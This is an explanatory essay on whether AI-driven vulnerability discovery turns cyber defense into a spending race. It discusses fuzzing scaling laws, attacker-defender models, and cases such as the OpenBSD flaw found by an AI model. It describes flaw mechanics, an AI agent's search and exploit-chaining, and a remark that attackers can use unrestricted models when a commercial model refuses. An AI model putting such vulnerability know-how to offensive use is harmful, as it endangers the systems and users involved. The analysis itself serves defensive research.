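# Vulnerability discovery with large computing budgets, and whether cyber defense becomes a spending race

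## Software flaws, how they are found, and what a spending race would be

Vulnerability discovery is the search for mistakes in software that someone could use to break a security rule, such as by reading another person's files, running commands on a machine they do not own, or knocking a service offline. Attackers look for these mistakes to use them, and defenders look for them to remove them. For decades the supply of skilled people limited both sides, but AI systems have loosened that limit. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, argues that discovery now grows with the money a searcher spends on AI services, while fixes are not being installed correspondingly faster. If he is right, security could become a contest of budgets, which a hospital or a volunteer software project would lose to a government. Whether this happens depends on how much more defenders must spend as attackers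 spend more, and on whether better-built software can free defenders from having to compete on spending.

A bug is any mistake in a program. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake that an attacker can use to break a security rule. Official usage is wider. The *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weak procedures and controls, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws, notes that they can arise at any point from design to deployment. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something forbidden. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know of or have not yet fixed, and a patch is the change to the code that fixes it. Once the patch is released, the flaw becomes an "N-day", which is publicly known but still present on every machine where the patch has not been installed.

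### One flaw, from the code to the fix

In November 1998 Provos, a security engineer, added a feature called selective acknowledgement to OpenBSD, a free operating system with a strong reputation for security. Computers on the internet number the data they send, and the receiver reports which numbers have arrived. Selective acknowledgement lets the receiver report ranges with gaps between them, so the sender resends only the missing data. OpenBSD kept a list of the gaps. As reports came in, it shortened or deleted old gaps and added new ones to the end. The code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start.

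The missing check was harmless on its own, but it became a problem because of how OpenBSD compared sequence numbers. These numbers are 32 bits long and return to zero after about 4.3 billion, and the code decided which of two came first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works when the numbers are close together but fails when they are about 2³¹ apart, which is half the full range. If an attacker sent a range that started about that far from the real traffic, the code treated the start as both before the only gap in its list and after everything acknowledged so far. It deleted the gap because of the first result, then tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one because of the second. This made it write to an invalid address and crashed the machine.

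Provos had reviewed the code himself, and the flaw stayed in use for 27 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how an AI model from their company, Anthropic, found it. The patch that OpenBSD (2026) published on 25 March, with code dated 19 March, adds the missing check on the start of the range and a second check that the list still has a gap to attach to. Anthropic announced the discovery on 7 April. Plura points out in *OpenBSD 7.9* that by then, anyone who used the system's automatic patching tool had been safe for two weeks. Everyone else had to rebuild and install the core of the operating system by hand. Plura also doubts that the flaw ever caused a crash in practice, and OpenBSD filed the patch as a reliability fix. The flaw let a stranger stop a machine, which breaks a security rule, but not take it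 over.

Fixes often arrive more slowly than that. Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, arose from three changes made in 2011, 2015 and 2017 that were each reasonable alone but together let any ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The finders reported it on 23 March 2026, the corrected code went into the main version of Linux on 1 April, and the public announcement followed on 29 April (Im, 2026, *Copy Fail*). A working exploit was public within a day of the announcement, and there were reports of attacks by 30 April (UCLA, 2026). By then Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, had released a stopgap that switched off the faulty component (Stanescu, 2026, *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*). One of the full updates is dated 19 May (Ubuntu, 2026, *USN-8277-1*), and the fix takes effect only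 after a restart (Ubuntu, *USN-8281-1*). The patch delay, which is the time between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its fix on the machines that need it, was at least 57 days for a machine that waited for the May update.

### Three ways to search

The oldest method is for a person to read the code, and the searcher pays for hours of scarce skill. Three auditors from Quarkslab, a security company, spent 100 working days on Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network, between May and September 2025. Reading the code took about a third of the time, and various kinds of testing took the rest. Brink (2025), which supports Bitcoin's developers, adds that two of the company's engineers first spent a week in its office learning how the software worked. Even so, the team had to limit itself to the most exposed components. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of OSTIF, a fund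 that arranges audits of open-source software (software whose source code anyone may read), lists 231 findings with security impact for $2.8 million, or about $12,000 each. Only 16 were of high or critical severity. The money also paid for fixes, reports and administration, so the searching alone cost less.

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. AFL++, a free and widely used fuzzer, first compiles the target in a special way so that each run records which parts of the code it reached. The user supplies a few ordinary inputs, such as valid image files. The fuzzer picks one, changes it at random, runs the target and checks the record. If the altered input reached new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a new starting point. If the program crashed or froze in a new way, the fuzzer saves that input, a step that a course chapter from the University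 of Wisconsin–Madison describes in detail. The fuzzer then repeats the process.

Recording which code each input reaches can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program rejects every file that does not begin with three particular bytes. Random guessing gets all three right about once in 16.8 million (256³) tries. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, a correct first byte reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and works on the next byte. This takes about 256 tries per byte, or about 770 in total. If the program compares all three bytes in a single step, a partly correct guess reaches no new code, and the fuzzer again needs millions of tries.

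Flaws triggered only by a single rare condition can therefore survive years of fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues describe one in FFmpeg, a video library and one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and records the numbers in a table, where 65,535 means "no slice here". Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, but a frame with 65,536 has a real slice numbered 65,535. FFmpeg treats that slice as an empty entry and writes outside its own memory. The bug dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for the next sixteen years.

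A fuzzing campaign uses mostly machine time, plus some hours of a person's work to prepare the target. Machine time is cheap, but in fuzzing experiments, finding new flaws at a steady rate has required exponentially more of it.

An AI agent works more like the human reader. It is a large language model, a system trained on text that can read and write prose and code, running in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that observes the current state, picks an action such as running a tool, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing the next action. Carlini and colleagues put the target program and its source code in a sealed environment and gave the model one paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program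 to test the guess, and repeated this until it could demonstrate a flaw or report that it had found none. They ran many copies, each starting from a different file so that they would not all find the same bug. The model had first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to hold something interesting, and the search began with the most likely files. A final copy then judged whether each report was real and worth attention.

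A suspected flaw counts as a finding only once running the program confirms it. Provos, who built an open-source agent system, reports in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that reading code without running it produces many false alarms, each of which takes a person time to dismiss. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*, some of Google's agents propose flaws and others try to disprove them, and a human consultant still reproduces every confirmed finding.

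AI companies charge for each token, a short chunk of text, that a model reads or writes. One investigation with Provos's system used about 10 million tokens and cost $30 or $150, depending on the model. The run in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, and it also produced several dozen other findings. Provos later reproduced the discovery for far less money, but he already knew which code to point the system at and had to steer it by hand. His later runs on other software did find new flaws, including an eighteen-year-old one that the system found without steering.

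In practice, researchers combine the three methods. After his agent had found the OpenBSD flaw by reading the code, Provos had a model write a fuzzer for that one function. Within seconds, the fuzzer had narrowed the trigger to a difference of two sequence numbers among 4.3 billion. CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* describes agents that set up and run fuzzers on their own. Copy Fail began with a researcher's hunch about one part of Linux, which he described to an AI tool in a few sentences before a scan that took about an hour.

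### Three possible relations between the budgets

Defenders can also spend money on measures other than searching for flaws. Hardening changes a system's design or the language it is written in to remove whole classes of flaws or make the remaining ones harder to exploit. Memory tagging, for example, is a processor feature that halts a program as soon as it misuses memory, instead of letting the mistake silently corrupt data. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program satisfies a written specification under stated assumptions. Unlike a fuzzer, which tests only a sample of the possible inputs, a proof covers all of them, but it gives no guarantee about properties missing from the specification or machines on which the assumptions fail.

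Let A be the amount attackers spend searching a piece of software for flaws, and let D(A) be the least its defenders must spend, on search and everything else, to keep the chance of a successful attack below an acceptable level. The dispute is about how D(A) changes as A increases.

The defender's spending may have to grow in proportion to the attacker's, so that D(A) = cA for some constant c. If attackers spend a hundred times more, so must the defender. Breunig takes roughly this view in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), arguing that security depends on who buys more tokens.

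The spending a defender needs to stay safe, D(A), may instead grow more slowly than the attacker's budget, A. If D(A) rises with the square root of A, a hundredfold increase in attack spending calls for a tenfold increase in defense spending. If it rises with the logarithm of A, the defender must add the same fixed sum each time attackers increase their spending tenfold. This is still a spending race, meaning that a defender stays safe only by raising its spending whenever attackers raise theirs, but a poorer defender can keep up. The spending ratio, which is the attacker's spending on searching the software divided by its defenders' spending on searching it, can rise a long way without the defender losing.

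The last possibility is that D(A) never exceeds some fixed sum F, however large A becomes, so once a defender has spent F, further attacker spending hardly matters. Provos argues for this one. He wants defenders to focus on what an attacker can do after finding any flaw, rather than on which flaws the attacker will find. If a company's servers cannot open connections to the outside, an intruder who has broken into one usually cannot fetch the tools for the next step, whichever flaw let them in. More searching would then give the attacker more ways into the server, but usually wouldn't help them get any further. F may still be large, and the controls need upkeep.

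Different programs, or different parts of one program, may well follow different relations. All three relations also describe software that doesn't change. New code brings new mistakes, so a fixed cost may recur with each release.

### What each side has in its favor

The best-known argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one usable flaw, while defenders must close them all. A defender who catches each of 100 flaws with 99% probability has only a 37% chance of catching every one. But attackers miss flaws too. If an attacker finds each flaw with 10% probability, independently of the defender, its chance of finding at least one that the defender missed is just under 10%. One flaw is also not always enough. Mythos Preview had to chain four together for one of its browser exploits, and it failed to build a working exploit from a flaw it found in a program that keeps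 cloud customers apart.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) collects further claims that attackers have the advantage. Fixes are slow and costly to roll out, with hospitals a standard example, and attackers can retry after failing, while defenders must keep their services running throughout. Provos adds that safety rules hinder honest users. A commercial model refused to finish an exploit he wanted in order to judge how severe a flaw was, whereas an attacker could have used an unrestricted model. *Cybersecurity AI* also tested whether attackers have a general advantage, in a contest where AI agents attacked rival machines while protecting their own. When only defenses that kept the service available counted, attack and defense did not differ significantly. The paper calls this near-parity, which somewhat overstates a null result, and does not extend the finding to old systems in real use.

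The defender can see the source code, but this advantage is shrinking because much important software is open source and Mythos Preview could also work on programs when it didn't have the code. A more durable advantage is that the defender can fix a flaw once for every user. A three-line change closed the OpenBSD flaw for everyone who installed it. Breunig notes that companies relying on the same open-source library can in effect pool what they spend on securing it, although a popular library is also a more valuable target. A program's maker can also search it for flaws before release, when no attacker has a copy. Carlini and colleagues expect this to favor defenders in the long run, but say attackers might gain first.

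*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats the defender's choice of which systems to build and which code to run as a crucial asymmetry. An attacker can pay for more searching but cannot change the program being searched. The defender can drop a feature, rewrite a component in a safer language or take a server off the internet, and attackers then lose the use of any flaws they had already paid to find there.

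## Fuzzing experiments: each further flaw costs more than the last

How much an attacker gains by paying for more searching depends on the discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct flaws found against the effort spent searching. Fuzzing offers the best measurements of this curve, because a machine can repeat the same search many times and log when it finds each flaw. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, start with the example of Google, which had run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects. As developers fix such bugs, the same machines find fewer new ones. Böhme and Falk's experiments suggest that finding new flaws at a steady rate takes exponentially more machines.

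### Four years of processor time

The experiments used two fuzzers of the same kind as AFL++. AFL, the forerunner of AFL++, runs a whole program as a user would from the command line. LibFuzzer, built at Google, calls one part of a program through a small test harness and stops at the first crash. The tests covered almost 300 open-source programs and took over four years of processor time. More than half of that time went to one program, libxml2, which reads XML files.

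| Set of programs | Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects | 263 | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| Fuzzer Test Suite, which Google uses to compare fuzzers | 25 | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| Well-known programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL | 6 | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for libxml2) | 10 |

Böhme and Falk measured flaws by counting the known vulnerabilities the fuzzer had found in the Test Suite and the OSS-Fuzz runs that had ended in a crash. They also measured how much of a program the fuzzer had reached, since it cannot find a flaw in code it never runs. They used four measures for this: the number of branches reached in the code, the number of "features" (which also record how often a branch ran), the number of inputs AFL kept as new starting points, and the share of AFL's coverage map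 that was filled.

The researchers simulated thousands of machines by rescaling the log of a single-machine run. For eight machines, they divided every time stamp by eight, so a find after six hours counted as a find after 45 minutes. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead.

### New flaws slowly, the same flaws quickly

Böhme and Falk's first empirical law is that exponentially more machines make only linearly more discoveries. Each doubling of the machines brought a roughly fixed number of new discoveries, so the results lay close to a straight line when plotted with machines on a logarithmic axis. On the OSS-Fuzz programs, R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 98.8% for crashes, 99.9% for features and 99.6% for branches. For the Test Suite's known vulnerabilities, it was 98.6% in one-minute searches with up to 256 machines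 and 97.3% in eight-minute searches with up to 32. In both cases, each doubling found about one more vulnerability across all 25 programs.

AFL did no better than the linear trend. It matched the trend on three of its six programs, with fits above 97% for the inputs it kept, and fell below it on the other three. On Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of AFL's coverage map in 45 minutes than eight did. The law therefore allows for gains that are linear or smaller.

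The second law is that with more machines, finding the same flaws takes proportionally less time. A single machine needed 5 hours and 40 minutes to find a certain set of vulnerabilities in the Test Suite, and 512 machines would need less than a minute. This is weak empirical evidence for the law, because the second figure comes from dividing every time stamp by 512, which guarantees the result. But the assumption is sound for purely random fuzzing. In a talk for Never Work in Theory, Böhme says that his computer tries about four billion random inputs in 6.3 seconds, and that 100 such machines would need 63 milliseconds.

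The third law describes how the chance of finding a particular flaw within a fixed time changes as machines are added. The chance stays near zero for a long while, climbs steeply, and then levels off near 100%, forming an S-shaped curve. The number of machines needed to reach the climb varies widely between flaws. One machine found the flaw in c-ares, a networking library, in all twenty of its twenty-second runs. The fuzzer never found the flaws in harfbuzz and lcms, which handle text and color.

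### Why the cost grows exponentially

A model of purely random fuzzing accounts for all three laws. Suppose each input has a fixed probability pᵢ of triggering flaw i. The chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them hits it is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the flaws gives the expected number of distinct flaws found:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

If one input in a million triggers a flaw, the fuzzer has a 1% chance of finding it after 10,000 inputs, 9.5% after 100,000, 63% after a million and over 99.9% after ten million. The flaw's contribution to S(n) follows this S-shaped curve from almost zero to a maximum of one, and nearly all of the rise happens while the number of inputs is within a factor of ten or so of 1/p.

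If seven flaws have probabilities of one in a thousand, one in ten thousand, and so on to one in a billion, the formula gives 2.74 expected flaws after 100,000 inputs, 3.74 after a million and 4.74 after ten million. Each further flaw takes ten times as many inputs as the one before. More generally, if there are k flaws in every tenfold band of probability, S(n) grows as k × log₁₀ n plus a constant, because the evenly spaced S-curves add up to a nearly straight line. The line continues only as long as there are flaws in every band, so for the law to hold while the budget grows a millionfold, the flaws' probabilities must span at least six orders of magnitude.

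Böhme and Falk name two cases in which the law fails. In the first, all flaws are equally easy to find. If a program had a thousand flaws, and each input had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing any given one, 100,000 inputs would find about 95 of them, a million would find 632, and ten million would find practically all. Adding machines would at first increase the number of flaws found almost proportionally, but would make no difference once practically none were left. In the second case, the program has only one flaw left. Doubling the machines then roughly doubles the chance of finding it, until the chance approaches 63%. But a searcher cannot know that only one flaw remains.

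They also simulated the sum, drawing probabilities between 1 and about one in four billion, with every doubling in that range equally likely. A single simulated flaw gave an S-curve, ten gave a wavy line, and a thousand gave a nearly straight line.

Böhme and Falk call this spread of probabilities a power law, in which a few flaws are very common and a great many are very rare. There is good evidence that discoveries in fuzzing have this long tail. In *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, Zhao and Liu (2016) traced 4,000 crashes in Linux programs to 363 distinct bugs and found that how often each bug turned up was consistent with a power law. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) compared six statistical distributions on seven benchmark programs and found that the Zipf–Mandelbrot distribution, a kind of power law, best fitted the discovery of new code.

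How much a larger budget helps depends on how quickly finding the next flaw gets harder. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of new finds after time t as R = C × t^(−α), where a larger α means the difficulty rises faster. If α is exactly 1, the total number of finds grows with the logarithm of time, as in the experiments. If α is ½, the total grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times the budget yields ten times as many flaws. If α is above 1, the total approaches a ceiling.

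The experiments favor the logarithm, but only narrowly. The OSS-Fuzz results span only an eightfold increase in machines. Over that range, a logarithm would fit even a square-root curve with an R² of about 98%, compared with the 98.8% to 99.9% that Böhme and Falk report. Over a 32-fold range, the R² would be about 94%, compared with their 97.3% for known vulnerabilities. A smaller power of the budget, such as the fifth root, would be very hard to distinguish from a logarithm on this evidence, but would give quite different predictions at a million times the budget.

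### An attacker with more machines than Google

Böhme and Falk illustrate the cost with a hypothetical. Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and no longer finds anything. It then fuzzes on 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. They write that an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month on 5 million machines has a chance of about 15% or less of finding an unknown critical bug. With 250 million machines, the attacker finds five or fewer such bugs.

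The 15% looks too low. It equals log 2 / log 100, the share of a hundredfold increase that a doubling covers on a logarithmic scale. That would be about right if Google's hundredfold increase, from 25,000 to 2.5 million machines, had found one bug, but it found five. Under the straight logarithmic law, the attacker with 5 million machines can therefore expect to find 5 × log 2 / log 100, or about 0.75, bugs. The words "or less" allow for programs on which returns fall faster than the law, but under the law itself the chance of at least one bug is about 53% if finds are independent.

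Both calculations assume that the attacker continues Google's run, which would not be true of a separate search. If the number of bugs found rises in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, the expected number of new bugs depends only on the ratio of the attacker's budget to the defender's. An attacker with a hundred machines would also expect to find five new bugs after a defender had used one machine, if the same relationship held for such small budgets.

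### What lies beyond the measured range

The vulnerability counts are narrower evidence than the phrase "each new vulnerability" suggests. The Test Suite curve covers 25 programs with one known flaw each, and LibFuzzer stops at its first crash, so each OSS-Fuzz program can also add only one crash per run. Both curves therefore rise when the fuzzer finds a flaw in the next-hardest program, not another flaw in the same one. Only the coverage curves follow one program through successive discoveries, and a fuzzer can reach a piece of code without finding the flaw in it. For example, reaching the flawed code in FFmpeg isn't enough to expose the flaw, which needs a frame with 65,536 slices.

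Böhme and Falk also removed the starting inputs that OSS-Fuzz projects supply, because the fuzzer often stopped making progress soon after it started with them. Their curves therefore describe a search from scratch. A defender who has fuzzed a program for years is further along the curve, where Böhme and Falk have far less data.

The longest run shows the risk of extending the line. AFL's coverage of libxml2 rose unexpectedly towards the end of the ordinary runs, so the researchers let the fuzzer continue for three months, the equivalent of 2,880 machines working for 45 minutes. The results followed two separate straight lines in succession, each with a fit above 99%, so extending the first would have given wrong predictions for the later results. A fuzzer could produce this pattern by getting past a check that had kept it out of a large part of the program.

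Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014) had explained why such surprises are unavoidable. One of the company's data scientists derived essentially the same formula six years before Böhme and Falk, and grouped flaws of similar difficulty together:

U(N) = Σ aᵢ × (1 − e^(−pᵢN))

Here U(N) is the number of distinct bugs found after N inputs, and aᵢ is the number of bugs in group i, each with discovery probability pᵢ. A model with one group fitted and extrapolated real fuzzing curves reasonably well, and a model with three groups fitted them almost perfectly.

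A curve made of three groups eventually flattens, while a logarithm never does, but the good fit is still compatible with the law of exponential cost because there may be more groups that the search has not yet detected. Suppose a program has two equally large groups of bugs, one easy to find and one very hard. Early in the search, the hard group contributes too little to detect, so the curve appears to level off at half the true total. Microsoft Research concludes that no method of extrapolation can reveal the hard group at this stage. Earlier work at the company is consistent with this. For most of the Windows Vista file readers that crashed at all, 500,000 inputs were enough to cause a crash, but one fuzzer's curve had still not flattened after 27 million inputs.

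### A better fuzzer moves the whole curve

Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter what the results meant in practice. Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed, and that better ways of changing inputs can cut the computing needed by orders of magnitude. Andrey Konovalov and Khaled Yakdan also thought that improving the fuzzer would help more than adding machines, and Böhme and Falk agreed.

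Under the formula, if a new fuzzer is ten times as likely to find each rare flaw with any given input, it finds with n inputs what the old one found with 10n. The curve shifts by one tenfold step but keeps its shape. The searcher needs 90% fewer machines to find the same flaws, but each further flaw still takes a growing multiple of the inputs needed for the last one. If the improvement helps far more with some flaws than with others, the curve's shape changes too.

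*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested fuzzers on programs with deliberately inserted bugs, many of which need one exact 32-bit value in the input. On its own, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 bugs in 24-hour runs. With a simple list of constants taken from the program, it found 655, because it no longer had to guess all four bytes at once.

The same programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them in hundreds of thousands of processor hours. This was partly because the setup lacked a tool for detecting memory errors and never used the command-line options that certain bugs required. But in the database program SQLite, the fuzzers also failed to reach 34% of the code blocks that the known bugs pass through. Most inserted bugs were at most one branch away from code that fuzzers reach easily, and adding machines sped up finding them proportionally.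 The natural bugs were further away, where *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* predicts that the computing needed grows exponentially. Much improved versions of AFL++ and another fuzzer, Honggfuzz, later found three of the four known bugs in one of the programs, but only occasionally.

Microsoft Research suspected that the spread of probabilities depends more on the fuzzer than on the program. A team can run a sophisticated fuzzer on many millions of inputs until it stops finding bugs, and then someone with five lines of Python finds more. If so, twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. A defender whose fuzzer has stopped finding bugs would also have learned little about what an attacker with a different method would find, and a curve measured with AFL could not predict how soon an AI agent's discoveries will slow down.

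By the same analysis, a software maker should keep fuzzing until the cost of finding and handling the next bug exceeds the cost of dealing with a vulnerability in released software multiplied by the chance that somebody finds or exploits it. State-funded attackers with political or military aims need not stop there. Microsoft Research therefore expected them to search more than commercial firms, other things being equal, and advised the firms to invest in varied and cleverer fuzzers instead of longer runs.

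### Later tests on real machines and changing code

Sharing work between machines mattered a great deal. In a preliminary check, Böhme and Falk found that 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their finds did little better together than 32 fuzzers with no coverage information. *UltraFuzz* (2020) presents a version of AFL in which a central scheduler hands out the work, and tests it on twelve programs with between 4 and 128 core-hours of computing. Coordination took only 0.4% of the machines' time on average. With the same amount of computing, the parallel fuzzer reached 1.09 times as many paths as a single copy of AFL at 4 core-hours, and 1.28 times as many at 128.

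This is a faster-than-proportional speed-up, and *UltraFuzz* suggests that it might threaten the law of exponential cost. The likely cause is that AFL gives an input more attempts after it leads to a new path. Two machines running at the same time can both trigger these extra attempts for the same path, so promising inputs get more attempts in total. The speed-up undermines the idea that real parallel fuzzing must do worse than the rescaled time stamps imply, but new discoveries still take a lot of computing. Across the twelve programs, 32 times the computing found between 1.3 and 4.6 times as many paths.

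The exact shape of the growth curve varied between libraries. On re2, a text-search library, the last doubling added 30 paths to 5,104, far fewer than logarithmic growth would give. On freetype, a font library, the last three doublings added about 2,100, 3,000 and 4,600 paths, which is faster than logarithmic growth. Paths are also an imperfect stand-in for flaws. In some cases, 128 fully occupied cores did worse than 64 working cores with another 64 idle.

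*DynamiQ* (2025), which also divides fuzzing work among cores, reports a similar mix on eighteen programs. Doubling the cores from five to ten raised coverage by 3.43%, and tripling them to fifteen raised it by 6.65%. The gain at fifteen cores is still small, but it is slightly more than the roughly 5.4% that a logarithmic curve matching the ten-core result would give.

Early flaws can still be cheap to find. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) estimates that AFL++ used an average of about 58.5 cents of computing for each bug it found in a standard benchmark, but predicts that the cost will grow exponentially as the search continues.

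Programs in real use also change while the fuzzers run. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.12 million short sessions on 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of the projects in the first session and 20% in the second. The share dropped below 5% at the 26th session, then stayed around a median of 2.19% for more than two thousand sessions. On unchanging code, a logarithmic curve would make the rate of new finds fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of sessions, to about 0.02% by the two-thousandth.

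New code is the most likely reason for the difference. Shirai and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' earlier finding that recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs studied. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) separated old bugs from new ones more directly. Discoveries declined over time in 94.6% of 562 OSS-Fuzz projects. The researchers then removed the bugs already in the code when fuzzing began, which were 47% of those they could trace to their origin. Of the 536 projects that still had enough data, only 51.9% showed a decline. Fuzzing had found a large share of the old bugs, but in almost half of the projects developers were adding new ones at least as fast as before.

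## Mathematical models of attackers and defenders searching the same code

A discovery curve describes one searcher, but security depends on what both the attacker and the defender find. An attacker gains only from flaws that it finds and the defender has missed. Attackers keep their finds secret, so nobody can count these flaws directly, and researchers have used models to estimate the number.

### A million equally rare bugs

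Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* uses an example to argue that the odds favor attackers. It supposes that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each so rare that finding it would take a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the British Army's list of informers, can test the software for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to keep him out, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

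In Anderson's example, a program has a million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours, so testing finds about one bug every thousand hours. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours in his first year and finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, tests for 10 million hours and finds about 10,000. That is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's. Anderson gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of a match, but that would take 100 million hours of testing. The corrected numbers strengthen his point that the attacker has the advantage. After ten years Paddy would have about ten bugs, and Brian would probably have missed nine of them.

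Brian needs far more hours than Paddy, but his hours don't have to grow in proportion to Paddy's. Brian needs about 2.3 billion hours, more than two million times Paddy's effort, to cut the expected number of bugs that Paddy finds and he misses to 0.1. If Paddy then works ten times as long, Brian needs another 2.3 billion hours, which doubles his total. After about 16 billion hours, Brian has probably found all million bugs, leaving Paddy nothing to gain from more work, but at 10 million hours a year that would take Brian 1,600 years.

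These results depend on every bug being equally hard to find, but in Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments, some bugs turned up within seconds and others never did.

### When difficulty varies, the spending ratio decides

Suppose instead that a program has b flaws for every doubling of difficulty, so that as many flaws take between 1,000 and 2,000 inputs to find as take between one and two million. The expected number of flaws found, S(n), then grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, n, rising by b each time n doubles.

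Let the defender run D inputs and the attacker, searching independently with the same kind of tool, run A. If one input triggers a certain flaw with probability p, the defender misses it with probability (1 − p)ᴰ and the attacker finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴬ. Multiplying the two gives (1 − p)ᴰ − (1 − p)ᴬ⁺ᴰ. Added up over all the flaws, this is S(A + D) − S(D), the number of flaws the defender would have found by searching for another A inputs. Since S rises by b with each doubling:

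Expected flaws found by the attacker and missed by the defender = b × log₂(1 + A/D)

This result follows from Böhme and Falk's sampling formula, though they do not state it. It depends only on the spending ratio A/D, not on the size of the budgets.

Their hypothetical about Google, in which a hundredfold increase in machines finds five bugs, gives b = 0.75. That value is illustrative, not measured. The last column below also assumes that the flaws are independent.

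| Attacker's spending ÷ defender's | Expected flaws only the attacker has | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 2 | 1.19 | 70% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 99% |

The earlier figure of 0.75 bugs for an attacker with twice Google's machines applies if the attacker continues Google's run. If the attacker runs a separate search instead, the figure rises to 1.19.

The defender must spend about ten times as much as the attacker to hold the expected number at 0.1, and more than a hundred times as much to hold it at 0.01. If the attacker doubles its budget, the defender must do the same, so this is a proportional spending race, D(A) = cA, with a large c. If a break-in by anyone counts as a failure, A is the combined spending of all attackers, and D is the combined spending of everyone who reports the vulnerabilities they find to the software's makers.

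A year after the Paddy example, Anderson reached an equivalent law in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* using reliability growth theory, which predicts how software improves as people test and repair it. After t hours of testing and fixing, the rate of further failures is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. A logarithmic discovery curve has this slope, with K = b/ln 2. The law matches an old rule of thumb from IBM's mainframe software, that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

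Anderson used the law to ask whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders. If hiding the code makes every flaw λ times harder for both sides to find, defenders remove fewer flaws but attackers find the remaining ones more slowly, and the two effects cancel. By the same reasoning, a better search tool that both sides can use gives neither side an advantage.

The defender can spend less if it has an advantage that the attacker lacks. Anderson's later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If the defender's searches became five times as efficient and the attacker's did not, the defender would need about twice the attacker's spending instead of ten times, but it would still have to double its budget whenever the attacker did.

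The later paper also lists the law's assumptions: there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent, testers find them at random, and makers fix them immediately. The law failed a rough check against real software. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so the law predicts that it would have been 10 to 20 times more reliable, but both were receiving about fifty vulnerability reports a year. Anderson suggests that Linux started with better code and that its users tested it more effectively. If he is right, K and t must both be known before the law can predict anything about a particular program.

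Small changes to the discovery curve also matter a great deal. The subtraction S(A + D) − S(D) works for any of the curves in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*. If finds grow with the square root of effort, a defender who is well ahead must spend 100 times as much when the attacker spends ten times as much. If finds grow with the fifth root, which would be hard to tell from a logarithm in the fuzzing data, the defender must spend about 18 times as much. If finds approach a ceiling, some fixed sum is enough against any attacker.

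### What ends the race

The logarithmic formula assumes that there are always harder flaws to find. Suppose instead that the hardest flaw in the program turns up once in a billion inputs, with b still at 0.75. On average, the defender has missed about 0.24 flaws after a billion inputs, just under 0.1 after 1.6 billion, and about 0.014 after three billion. Even an attacker with unlimited money cannot find more flaws than are left, so the defender's bill has an upper limit that depends on how hard the hardest flaw is to find, not on the attacker's budget.

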